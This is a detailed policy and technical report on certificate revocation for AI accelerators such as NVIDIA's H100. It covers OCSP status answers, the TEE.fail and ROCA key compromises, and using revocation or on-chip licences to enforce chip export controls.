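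NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample answer with the status "good", valid for exactly 24 hours from 05:56:09 GMT on 11 September 2024. The sample concerns a certificate for reference values, not one that identifies a GPU. The issuer is a CA named "NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002", where GH100 is the chip inside the H100. Answers about device certificates may be valid for equally long, but the sample does not establish that.

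The sample answer was signed with a separate responder key that the CA had certified for this purpose. Someone who stole the responder key could not create certificates but could report revoked ones as good. The responder's certificate was valid for three years and carried a marker that exempts it from status checks. *RFC 9919*, a version of OCSP for very large systems, also recommends the marker but advises issuers to keep such certificates relatively short-lived. A thief could use a stolen key until its certificate expired.

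NVIDIA's verification software includes a nonce in its queries by default and reports whether the same nonce came back. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the version that customers run themselves, lists an option to turn the nonce off and another to query a different server. With the nonce off, a substitute server can replay an old "good" answer until that answer expires, though it cannot forge a status because it lacks the responder's key.

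### Certificates on hold

A CA can also revoke a certificate temporarily by giving "certificateHold" as the reason. It can later lift the hold or make the revocation permanent. A hold suits a case that is still under investigation, such as a chip that its owner has reported missing or a suspected flaw in a driver.

NVIDIA treats a hold differently from other revocations. It adds a warning to the attestation results, and its local software has an option that lets attestation continue while a certificate for reference values is on hold. A customer can therefore keep using a driver while NVIDIA investigates it. NVIDIA describes the option only for reference values, so a GPU whose own certificate is on hold would presumably still fail attestation.

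Software that accepts every certificate on hold could accept a forged one, unless it also checks the revocation date. When a responder answers "revoked" for a certificate that the CA has no record of issuing, Santesson and colleagues require it to give "certificateHold" as the reason and 1 January 1970 as the date. Public websites avoid this problem because, as Mozilla notes, the industry's rules forbid holds on their certificates.

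### Illustration: a revoked chip and a 24-hour answer

Suppose answers about a GPU's certificate last 24 hours, as in NVIDIA's sample, and a verifier stores each answer until it expires. The verifier receives a "good" answer at 05:56 on Monday, and NVIDIA revokes the certificate at 06:00. The stored answer remains valid until 05:56 on Tuesday, so the GPU can still pass verification for 23 hours and 56 minutes after the revocation. If revocations happen at random times of day, the average delay is 12 hours.

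An inaccurate clock can lengthen the delay. Passing the answer through several caches does not, because the expiry time is part of the signed answer. Ito and colleagues let verifiers accept answers for a short time after expiry to allow for differences between clocks. They mention one day as a possible allowance where good time synchronisation is unavailable, which would raise the maximum delay in this example to 48 hours.

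A verifier that sends a nonce with every query avoids the delay from stored answers, but it still learns of a revocation only when it next asks. A customer who attests a GPU only once, at the start of a 30-day training run, will not notice a revocation on the second day. A status service also cannot help before the issuer knows about the problem. If a thief copies a key in March and NVIDIA finds out in June, the chip's status remains "good" for those three months.

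### When the verifier cannot reach the server

A verifier that gets no answer from the responder has to accept the chip or refuse it. Santesson and colleagues have the verifier refuse, suspending acceptance of the certificate until the responder replies.

Accepting the chip when its revocation status is unavailable keeps work going during an outage, but it also lets whoever controls the network disable the check. In confidential computing, the verifier often runs inside a virtual machine on the operator's own server, so an operator with a revoked GPU could block the query. The operator could also forge an error message, since OCSP error messages are unsigned. Customers who run the verifier on their own premises are less exposed to this.

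Refusing the chip prevents the evasion but makes every new job depend on the status server. According to NVIDIA, its remote attestation service does this, returning an error code and no attestation results when a status query fails. An outage, or an attacker who flooded the server with queries, would then block honest operators along with dishonest ones.

Refusal is the better choice for a customer about to send medical records or the weights of a valuable model. An hour's wait usually does little harm, and the customer cannot recall the data once it is sent. The case for refusal is weaker when a long job is already running, because much of the data has reached the GPU and stopping would waste the work. A relying party could refuse new jobs immediately and let running ones continue for a fixed time while it waits for an answer.

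A verifier can often avoid the choice by using a stored answer that has not expired, or by falling back on a CRL. The computer under test can also fetch the signed answer and send it with its certificates, so the verifier needs no connection to the status server. This is called stapling. The operator cannot alter the answer but can choose which one to send, so after an afternoon revocation it could still send that morning's "good" answer.

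These measures do not fully solve the problem for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* states that even a local verifier needs the company's online services. For air-gapped sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

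A stored answer cannot contain a nonce that the verifier has just generated, so the site has to judge freshness by the clock. If answers are valid for 24 hours, someone must bring in new ones every day. If NVIDIA signed answers that were valid for 30 days, someone could bring them in monthly, but a revoked chip could keep passing the check for up to 30 days. The clock also needs protection, because an operator who set it back could make an expired "good" answer look current.

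### What the queries reveal

Each OCSP query shows NVIDIA which certificate someone is checking, when, and from which internet address. Over time, the queries could reveal roughly how many GPUs a customer runs and when new ones arrive. They could also show that a chip has moved to another company. If the caller sends an access credential, which the service supports, NVIDIA can link the queries to an account.

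Encryption hides the queries from outsiders but not from NVIDIA. The company's documentation gives an address for reaching the service over an encrypted connection, but the ConnectX-7 certificate on the IETF page lists an address for an unencrypted one. Anyone on the network path could read a query sent to that second address.

Downloading a CRL reveals much less, because the server's operator learns only that someone is checking certificates from a particular CA. An on-site cache can give similar privacy if it collects answers for many chips in advance. If it contacts NVIDIA only when a verifier asks about a particular chip, NVIDIA still learns about the first request for each chip.

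### One chip, one factory or one product line

To revoke a single H100, NVIDIA would revoke the GPU's device identity certificate. The GPU would then have no valid chain, whatever firmware it ran. NVIDIA could instead revoke a CA higher in the chain. This would add only one entry to the CRL, and a verifier that checks the whole chain would reject every chip below that CA.

The number of honest owners affected differs greatly. Suppose that NVIDIA has made 2 million GPUs of one model in four factories, each with five intermediate CAs, and that each intermediate CA has certified 100,000 GPUs. Also suppose that attackers have extracted the keys of 200 GPUs, all certified by the same intermediate CA.

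| What NVIDIA revokes | New CRL entries | GPUs rejected | Honest GPUs among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The 200 device certificates | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| One intermediate at the factory | 1 | 100,000 | 99,800 |
| All five intermediates at the factory | 5 | 500,000 | 499,800 |
| The model CA | 1 | 2,000,000 | 1,999,800 |

Revoking individual certificates is best here if NVIDIA knows which 200 chips are affected. If it knows only that they came from one production run, it has to choose between rejecting thousands of uncompromised GPUs and leaving the stolen keys in use. With a single intermediate per factory, the smallest group that NVIDIA could revoke at once would be 500,000 GPUs.

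If the attacker has stolen the intermediate's own key, NVIDIA would have to revoke the intermediate, and all 100,000 real GPUs under it would lose their valid certificate chains. NVIDIA could then certify the same GPU public keys under a new intermediate. The keys fused into the chips would not need to change, because the thief copied the intermediate's key and not the chips' keys. But NVIDIA would need a reliable record of which public keys belong to real chips. It could not identify the forgeries by their dates, because the thief can backdate a certificate to before the theft.

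## Revoking keys that have been copied or exposed

Revocation is best suited to cases where someone has obtained a chip's private key. Someone has to notice the theft before the issuer can revoke the key. The issuer then has to work out whether only that chip is affected or whether keys could be stolen in the same way from every chip of that design.

### How a copied key comes to light

A signature made with a copied key passes verification, because verification shows only that the signer had the key. The chip still has its key and still works, so its owner may never suspect a theft. Evidence of copying has to come from unusual activity under the chip's identity.

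One sign of a copied key is the same identity appearing in two places. If verifiers in Frankfurt and Singapore receive fresh reports under the same H100's identity within a minute, at least one report did not come from a GPU in its expected location. The reports may also disagree, for example if the real GPU runs old firmware and the forger claims the latest version. A relay can also make one identity appear in two places without a copied key, because a decoy in Singapore could be forwarding challenges to the real GPU in Frankfurt. Investigators can tell the two apart by switching off the real GPU, since new reports will keep arriving only if someone has a copy of the key.

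Another sign that a key has been copied is more signatures than one device could produce. If a GPU needs one second to produce a report, it can produce at most 86,400 a day, so a count of 500,000 in a day would prove that other computers were signing with its key too. This check would miss a thief who signed few enough reports to keep the total below the limit.

Both signs appear only when someone compares reports from different verifiers. NVIDIA could make some of these comparisons using the queries its status service receives, but stored answers, on-site caches and downloaded revocation lists hide many checks from it. A query sent through another company's verification service also does not show where the customer is. These arrangements protect customers' privacy, but they also make cloned identities harder to detect.

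The theft of a key is much easier to notice if the thief publishes the key or a tool that signs with it. Anyone can then obtain a forged report, read the certificate that comes with it and alert the issuer.

A thief who uses the key quietly may leave none of these signs. The thief may even be the chip's operator, who could switch off the real GPU and use only the copy. A thief can also copy the key long before misusing it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, on Intel's support forum, a customer named Elod pointed out that someone could copy a processor's key months or years before the processor is installed, for example before selling it second-hand.

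### Intel's revocation after TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they had obtained genuine attestation keys from Intel server processors, including some in fully updated machines. They called the attack TEE.fail, after "trusted execution environment", the term for protected areas such as Intel's SGX and TDX. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

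The researchers also built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists so that reports from the bot should fail verification. It told customers to make sure their copy of the list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, twelve days after its first public statement on the attack. In the notice, Intel directed them to the list for the Platform CA, which certifies multi-processor servers, but did not state how many certificates it had revoked.

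The bot came with a sample verification tool that kept accepting the fake reports because its copy of the revocation list predated the update. The old list still had a valid signature and did not include the bot's certificate. A verifier that enforces the list's next-update date will eventually reject the old list, but one that ignores the date could accept the forgeries indefinitely. Intel's revocation therefore depended on every customer with a stored list replacing it.

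Intel also asked customers to report any genuine key they suspected was being used maliciously. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers this reliance on reports a weakness, because the manufacturer must first learn of a compromise and may then take time to publish the revocation. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a machine also certify it, so that the organisation can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for Intel.

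The revocation invalidated the key behind the bot but did not fix the weakness that exposed it. Someone who repeated the attack on another server would obtain a different key, with a certificate that Intel had no reason to revoke. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the research covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. To exclude every machine that might be exposed, Intel would have to revoke the certificates of all three product groups, which would reject many honest operators.

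### What the manufacturers declared out of scope

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, and Intel said the attack did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. On AMD processors, the TEE.fail researchers had extracted signing keys belonging to software inside protected virtual machines. Revoking a processor's certificate would not cancel those keys, so their owners have to replace them.

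A manufacturer that calls an attack "out of scope" does not promise protection against it, but may still provide some. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model. AMD released firmware updates anyway, as an extra layer of defence, and listed a platform-information bit that indicates the fix.

The exclusion matters to customers of confidential computing because the operator of a rented machine has physical access to it. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes an NVIDIA claim that its technology protects data even from "anyone with physical access to the servers". TEE.fail undermines that claim without compromising the GPU's key. An attacker can use a stolen CPU key to forge the report that a protected virtual machine is handling the data,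 then run the AI workload without protection.

In that attack, the GPU and its certificate are genuine, so NVIDIA's status service would correctly report the certificate as "good". Intel certified the CPU key, so Intel has to revoke it. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a bulletin on TEE.fail comparable to Intel's and AMD's, or to have announced the revocation of any GPU's identity certificate in 2026.

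### What can restore trust

The remedy depends on which secret leaked and how many chips share the weakness. In the table, a "fixed secret" is one that firmware cannot change, such as a fused device identity key or the value a processor derives its keys from.

| What happened | Revocation | Firmware update with new certificates | Hardware replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied one chip's fixed secret | Blocks the thief and the real chip | Does not help | Needed for that chip |
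| A flaw exposed firmware-dependent keys across a design | Needed if verifiers still accept the old firmware | Restores trust | Not needed |
| A flaw exposed fixed secrets across a design | Rejects every chip of the design, or only the known victims | Does not help chips whose secrets have already leaked | Needed for those chips |
| Someone stole a CA's signing key | Needed for that CA's certificate | New certificates needed, but no firmware update | Not needed |

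If someone copies an H100's device identity key, NVIDIA can revoke the certificate, but the real GPU will then fail verification too because it signs with the same key. A new certificate for that key would not help, since whoever copied the key could use that certificate as well. Customers who require attestation will need a different GPU.

The identity of an Intel server with several processors depends on root keys that the processors establish after assembly. Sakurai notes that an organisation can use SGX Factory Reset when it deploys a machine to clear information that someone could later use to forge reports. But a reset doesn't revoke a certificate that Intel issued for the old keys, so someone who copied those keys could keep signing under the old identity until Intel revoked the certificate.

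Elod asked Intel about a related procedure, in which the owner would renew a server's keys, inspect the machine and then lock it up so that nobody could copy the new keys. The question had no public reply as of November 2025.

### Firmware recovery with new certificates

Intel and AMD tie their processors' keys to firmware versions so they can recover from a firmware flaw without replacing hardware. Intel calls its procedure Trusted Computing Base Recovery. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

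1. Intel releases corrected firmware with a higher security version.
2. The operator installs it, and the processor derives a new Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
3. The operator obtains a certificate for the new key from Intel.
4. Intel publishes new reference data that marks the old version as out of date.
5. Verifiers download the data and decide whether to refuse machines that still report the old version.

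An attacker who copied the old PCK cannot compute the new one without the secret it is derived from. The old certificate remains genuine, but it contains the old security version, so a strict verifier can reject it without checking a revocation list.

The fifth step can take a year. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists recovery rounds that began in May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. Intel makes the new reference data available immediately to verifiers that request it, but waits twelve months before making it the default. In December 2026, a verifier with default settings therefore still checks machines against the August 2025 data. Data from the February 2026 round, which concerns only TDX, becomes the default on 10 February 2027.

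Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* explains that an immediate change could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users, whose machines still lack the update. Some fixes load while the machine is running, but others need a restart and new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer. The delay is reasonable for a flaw that is hard to exploit. But if the flaw has let attackers copy keys, a verifier with default settings may accept those keys for up to a year after the flaw becomes public. A relying party with valuable data should request the early version.

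Operators and verifiers also have to fetch the new material. Intel's reference data for several processors had required a start-up firmware update for a flaw that a simpler update could fix, so properly patched machines failed to get the best result. After correcting the data in an August update, Intel told infrastructure providers to obtain new PCK certificates and told customers with caches to refresh them.

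AMD publishes the minimum patch level that verifiers should require. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives a minimum SEV-SNP firmware level of 28 for EPYC 9004 processors and 5 for the newer EPYC 9005, whose levels are numbered separately.

Some flaws require certificate revocation as well as a firmware update. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a 2026 vulnerability that could let a privileged local attacker falsify a TPM's attestation keys. An attacker who can decrypt the random value that a CA uses to test a TPM might obtain a certificate for a key that is not in the TPM. New firmware prevents further attempts, but a certificate the CA has already issued for a false key stays valid until the CA revokes it.

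### When the secret under the firmware leaks

Firmware recovery fails if the attacker has the secret from which the processor derives all its versioned keys. AMD's older SEV processors signed reports with a single unchanging key. AMD introduced the VCEK so that a flaw in one firmware version would not expose the keys of later versions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root VCEK seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone.

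With that seed, an attacker can derive the processor's VCEK for any patch level, including ones AMD has not yet released. A verifier that requires the latest firmware will still accept a forged report, because the attacker can sign it with the key for that firmware. A firmware update might stop attackers from extracting more seeds, but it cannot make an already extracted seed secret again.

AMD can't easily revoke one such processor's certificates either, because all VCEK certificates have the same serial number. It could stop issuing certificates for the processor's hardware identifier, but the existing ones would remain valid, so relying parties would need a separate list of rejected identifiers. If AMD didn't know which processors' seeds had been exposed, its alternative would be to revoke the CA for the whole Milan generation.

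In another case, Intel warned users but did not announce a revocation. On 31 March 2026, a researcher reported extracting a "Global Wrapping Key" from an Intel Gemini Lake chip. Intel (2026) said chips of this type use the key to decrypt their individual SGX keys. It said the problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. These are inexpensive Pentium and Celeron processors, not data-centre parts.

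Intel (2022), an advisory revised in April 2026, describes the flaw as a default cryptographic key in the hardware and promises no additional mitigations. Intel later said it had made "informational changes" to its attestation service, which now refers to the advisory for the first affected platform. Relying parties must decide for themselves whether to keep accepting these chips. That is tolerable for an old consumer product, but it would be much harder to accept for the main processor in a cloud provider's servers.

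### A billion chips with weak keys

The largest known failure of device keys came from a fault in how chips generated them. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw in a software library on security chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two secret primes. The library chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made the factoring far easier.

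An attacker needed only the public key, which certificates distribute. Computing the private key cost an estimated $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key and $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key. Every RSA key that an affected chip had generated was weak. Some of the chips dated from 2012, and the products had passed formal security certification.

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports that the vulnerability affected at least a billion chips. They included TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu, and chips in identity documents in about a dozen countries. In Estonia, it affected 800,000 identity cards, which people used to sign documents and access almost 5,000 public and private services.

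The response took most of a year. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February and announced it publicly on 16 October. The Estonian authority says the expected warnings from vendors and international channels failed, and it learned of the flaw from researchers. According to EDRi (2017), a digital-rights organisation, the authority learned of the flaw about a month and a half before the Estonian police announced the problem and called the cards "completely secure". CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reports that the authorities reassessed the danger after other researchers announced an attack that could be more than ten times faster in some cases.

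Estonia suspended the affected certificates on 3 November, nine months after Infineon learned of the flaw. Other countries revoked theirs instead. Estonian officials had found no sign of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Estonian cardholders could get new certificates at a police service point or from any computer with internet access and a card reader.

The remote repair worked because the cards could make new keys. Their firmware contained several cryptographic libraries, and the Estonian authority says that without them the country would have suffered much more. Nemec and colleagues found no weakness in the elliptic-curve keys that the same chips generated, so one remedy was to change the algorithm, and another was to generate an RSA key elsewhere and load it onto the chip. A software update alone did not help, because the old keys remained weak until their owners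 replaced them.

An accelerator with a fused identity key could not recover in this way, because its firmware cannot replace the key. Even if the chip could derive a new key, the CA would need proof that the new public key came from a real chip. A signature with the old key would not prove this, since an attacker could compute the old key. A manufacturer that holds the chip's underlying secret could calculate the new public key itself, as AMD and Intel do for firmware updates. A manufacturer without a record of that secret would need the chip to hold another secret, or need to bring the chip back to a trusted facility.

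### Signatures that may be backdated

Revocation stops a thief from passing new checks, but it does not settle what to do with reports that verifiers accepted earlier. Suppose an H100 signs one report a day during a 90-day training run starting on 1 April, and the operator stores the reports for an auditor. In August, a copy of the GPU's identity key appears online. Anyone with the key could forge all 90 reports in an afternoon, and the auditor could not distinguish the forgeries from the real reports by their signatures.

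A nonce gives less protection in a stored report than in a live check, because it does not show how long after the challenge someone signed the report. In August, a thief who has the copied key and can read the stored records can sign a new report with a nonce from April.

The auditor therefore needs evidence, independent of the chip's key, that each report existed before the leak. The verifier could have kept a hash of every report on the day it arrived, or an outside timestamping service could have signed the hash.

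The CA can state an invalidity date for the key, but someone has to estimate it. If the date is 1 June, the 61 reports from April and May would still be trusted, but the 29 from June would not. This works only for reports whose dates can be confirmed independently, because someone who steals the key can backdate a report forged in August to May. If the theft might have happened before the operator bought the GPU, none of the 90 reports can be trusted. A dishonest operator could also use this uncertainty by leaking its own key and then dismissing an embarrassing report as a forgery.

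Someone who steals a CA's key can also backdate certificates. A CA can prepare for this by publishing a dated hash, daily, of the full list of certificates it has issued. After a theft, it could release the last list from before the key was at risk, and verifiers could reject any certificate that is dated earlier than the list but missing from it.

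## Revoking chips that have been diverted, and who would enforce it

Diverting a chip, unlike stealing its key, does not make its certificate misleading. If a smuggler moves an H100 from Malaysia to a data centre in China, the certificate still identifies a genuine NVIDIA part. Revoking it would penalise whoever holds the chip, in the hope of making smuggled chips less useful and so less worth smuggling.

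The case for revoking diverted chips needs four premises.

1. The issuer can tell which certificate belongs to the diverted chip.
2. Someone learns of the diversion.
3. Someone has the authority to revoke a certificate for this reason.
4. A relying party then refuses the chip something that its holder wants.

### Matching a chip to its certificate

Customs papers and invoices identify servers by model and serial number, but revoking a certificate requires the certificate's own serial number. Smugglers also try to keep the paperwork from matching the hardware, as in the alleged relabelling with a hair dryer. Investigators who hear that servers went to China may know the model and quantity but none of the certificate serial numbers.

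A reliable record made before export would solve most of this. A server maker could challenge each GPU on the assembly line and record its certificate's serial number with the server's number and the buyer's name. False labels and invoices later in the supply chain would not change that record.

The record also lets investigators identify diverted chips by elimination. Suppose a company in Thailand buys 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and about 500 of the servers go to China. Inspectors ask the company to produce the other 1,500 and challenge every GPU in them, with the servers disconnected from outside networks. The company cannot present one GPU twice, because each has its own key. If 12,000 GPUs respond, the remaining 4,000 certificates belong to GPUs in the missing servers.

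The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip smuggling, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 makes this record optional. To support revocation, the record would also have to include each chip's certificate.

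### Learning of the diversion

A certificate doesn't show where the chip is now. A GPU that stops attesting may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on an isolated network. Even the chip maker may still be unsure after inspecting a customer's site.

NVIDIA, for example, stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, in June 2025. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the decision followed inspections at which Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA look at some of the boxes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also told senators, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." NVIDIA was suspicious enough to give up a customer, but had not concluded that any particular chip had been diverted.

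Investigators can also learn that chips have been diverted by seizing a shipment, reading a smuggler's messages or hearing from an employee. Where the owner cooperates, location reports can help, because they can be accurate enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such reports are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

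The Chip Security Act would supply further leads. The text that Rehman quotes would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. It would first allow a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. A failed confirmation is a good reason to investigate a chip but not to revoke it, because a broken network connection could also cause the failure.

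### Authority to revoke for this reason

NVIDIA controls the revocation of an H100's identity certificate, so a government would have to order or persuade the company to act.

NVIDIA's certificate confirms a part's origin, and critics could fairly say that it shouldn't be used to judge a later owner's conduct. A hospital that rents a GPU wants to know whether the chip's key is safe. If "revoked" can mean either a stolen key or a breach of export terms, the hospital may turn down a chip that would have protected its patients' records. It may also get used to ignoring revocations and miss one issued for a stolen key.

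The CA can reduce the confusion by stating its reason. The X.509 rules that Cooper and colleagues set out include a reason code called "privilegeWithdrawn", which fits a breach of export terms better than the code for a compromised key. NVIDIA already includes the revocation reason in its results for the certificates behind driver reference values. But a more accurate reason also weakens the revocation as a penalty, because a hospital that can see the key is safe might decide to accept the chip.

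A better arrangement would use two separate certificates. NVIDIA's identity certificate would continue to certify that the chip is genuine, and an export authority or its agent would issue a second, renewable certificate confirming that the current holder is allowed to have it. Relying parties could then decide which certificate they need to check, and NVIDIA would not have to revoke a genuine chip's identity certificate to punish someone for diverting it.

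The legal authority to revoke could come from the sales contract, or from a condition in the export licence that warns the buyer in advance. American export regulations already forbid companies to service an item they know was exported unlawfully. It is unclear whether a "good" answer from a status server counts as servicing, but the rule gives NVIDIA firm grounds for refusing repairs and technical support.

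### What a refusal costs in three cases

The cost to the holder depends on what the chip is for.

Suppose a company in China buys 2,000 smuggled GPUs and trains its own models in its own building. It trusts its own staff, so it doesn't need signed attestation reports from its machines. NVIDIA could revoke all 2,000 certificates, and the company would lose nothing as long as it kept the chips. Their resale price might fall, because some later buyers would want chips that pass attestation. Revocation therefore has little effect on the use that most concerns export-control officials, because nobody running such a cluster would refuse to use a revoked chip.

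When an operator rents chips to customers who demand attestation, revocation can cost it money, but less than the number of revoked chips suggests. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs, and customers who insist on attestation rent 2,000 of them. If NVIDIA revokes 1,000 certificates, the operator can move those customers to the other 9,000 GPUs and rent the revoked ones to customers who don't check, without losing any business. If NVIDIA revokes 9,000, only 1,000 GPUs can still pass attestation, so the operator loses half of its business from customers who require it.

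The penalty therefore works best against an operator most of whose chips are smuggled and most of whose customers demand attestation. Few operators are likely to fit both descriptions. Customers demand attestation because they don't want the operator to see their data, and an operator with many smuggled GPUs would do better to look for customers who don't demand it. Some of those customers may use the operator because no lawful supplier would serve them.

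**Chips that need updates or support.** NVIDIA publishes its data-centre drivers online, and the holder of a diverted chip can download them with any computer. Revoking the GPU's certificate does not by itself stop the driver from working. To exclude one chip, NVIDIA would have to make the software check the chip's status and refuse to run if the check failed, or encrypt each update so that only approved chips could decrypt it. The holder could still keep using the version that already worked.

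A diverted chip without manufacturer support becomes less useful over time. Old drivers eventually don't support new software and leave known flaws unfixed. The holder may have to rely on independent repairers to replace failed parts. A rack of 72 connected GPUs probably depends more on the manufacturer's engineers than a single server does. Withholding support could therefore shorten a smuggled rack's useful life, but NVIDIA can do this without revoking anything, by checking a serial number against its sales records.

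### What each enforcer could withhold

| Who refuses | What it could withhold | How the holder could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | Attestation results, updates, support and future sales | Keep old software, use other repairers, buy through another company |
| A cloud company | Space in its data centre or a listing on its rental service | Run the chips privately |
| Customers | Confidential data and rental fees | Serve customers who do not check |
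| Model developers | The keys that decrypt private model weights | Use open-weight models or train its own |
| The chip's own firmware | Computation | Defeat the protection or keep the chip on older firmware |

The most powerful thing a chip maker can refuse is future sales. NVIDIA ended its sales to Megaspeed without having to prove where any chip was, and an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips has a strong reason to avoid the same treatment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud providers must also join NVIDIA's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. This pressure works on companies that buy openly, but not on a front company set up to place one order, because it has no future purchases to protect.

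A cloud company can check chips before connecting them, including chips that belong to someone else. But it has little reason to check its own if it knew they were diverted when it bought them.

Model developers could help enforce revocation by encrypting their weights and releasing the key only to GPUs with valid certificates. Many cloud operators want to run leading private models because they can charge for access to them. The holder of a revoked GPU would lose that business, but could still run any model whose weights are public.

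All of these refusals leave the chip able to compute. To reach the private cluster, the refusal has to come from the chip.

### Operating licences checked on the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module on each chip. The module stops the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, it has a current operating licence. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, examines a related idea, offline licensing, which does not need a permanent network connection.

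A renewable licence could work as follows.

1. The chip generates a nonce and puts it in a licence request with its identifier.
2. The operator sends the request to the licence issuer, or carries it out of an isolated site on a storage device.
3. The issuer checks its records, and perhaps asks for proof of location, then signs a licence that contains the identifier, the nonce and a limit.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored inside it. It then discards the nonce, so nobody can load the same licence twice.
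5. The chip counts down towards the limit, which can be a period of time or an amount of computation. When it reaches the limit, it slows down or stops.

Revoking a chip's certificate has an effect only if the issuer acts and a verifier notices the revocation. A chip that runs on an expiring licence stops working unless the issuer renews the licence, so no outside verifier is needed. Even a company that never attests its chips would still need those renewals.

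If a million exported GPUs have 90-day licences, the issuer has to renew about 11,000 licences a day. A chip that a smuggler takes at a random point in its licence period runs for another 45 days on average, provided the issuer refuses the next renewal. Licences of 30 days would cut that average to 15 days and raise renewals to about 33,000 a day.

The issuer still has to know which renewals to refuse. If it renews every chip unless it has a complaint, a smuggler can request licences through the original buyer for as long as the diversion stays secret. The issuer can prevent this only by requiring evidence of where the chip is at each renewal, such as an inspection or a credible location measurement. An owner who failed to provide it would lose the use of the chip without anyone having to prove a diversion, which makes the method effective but hard on owners with a technical problem.

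The hardware requirements depend on how determined the smuggler is. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver. It requires a chip that accepts only signed firmware, blocks rollback to older versions, and has protected memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie says public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features. But someone holding an already smuggled H100 has no reason to install an update that would shut it down, and Petrie acknowledges that this version is open to physical attacks.

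A sturdier version has to be built into the silicon. If one circuit decides whether the chip may run, an attacker with laboratory equipment needs to defeat only that circuit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through an accelerator, each checking the licence independently, so an attacker would have to disable a great many of them on every chip. Chip makers could build the blocks from standard circuit components, but could add them only to new designs, so the millions of accelerators already in use would be unaffected.

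Licences also make chip owners dependent on the issuer. If the issuer goes offline for longer than the licence period, every honest owner's chips stop working. Someone who steals the issuer's signing key can keep smuggled chips running, and someone who destroys the key or controls the issuer can halt entire data centres.

### The argument over kill switches

This dependence was central to a dispute in 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors.

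Five days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, Reber (2025), replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that NVIDIA's GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. Reber's main argument was that any built-in means of disabling a chip without its owner's consent is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will try to use. Reber gave the example of the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 built to let the government decrypt messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. In December 2025 NVIDIA repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology.

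The objection is strong against on-chip licences. Advocates can reply that a published mechanism is not a secret backdoor and that owners would know about it before they bought, but the danger of a single point of failure would remain. The objection is much weaker against certificate revocation, which adds no circuit or code that could stop the chip.

China's suspicion is also understandable. A Chinese buyer has no practical way to prove that a GPU lacks a hidden off-switch, and has read about American bills that would require new security mechanisms in exported chips. If buyers believe Washington can turn off their computers, some will choose other suppliers even if American chips have no such feature. American chip makers therefore have a legitimate commercial interest in stopping that belief from spreading.

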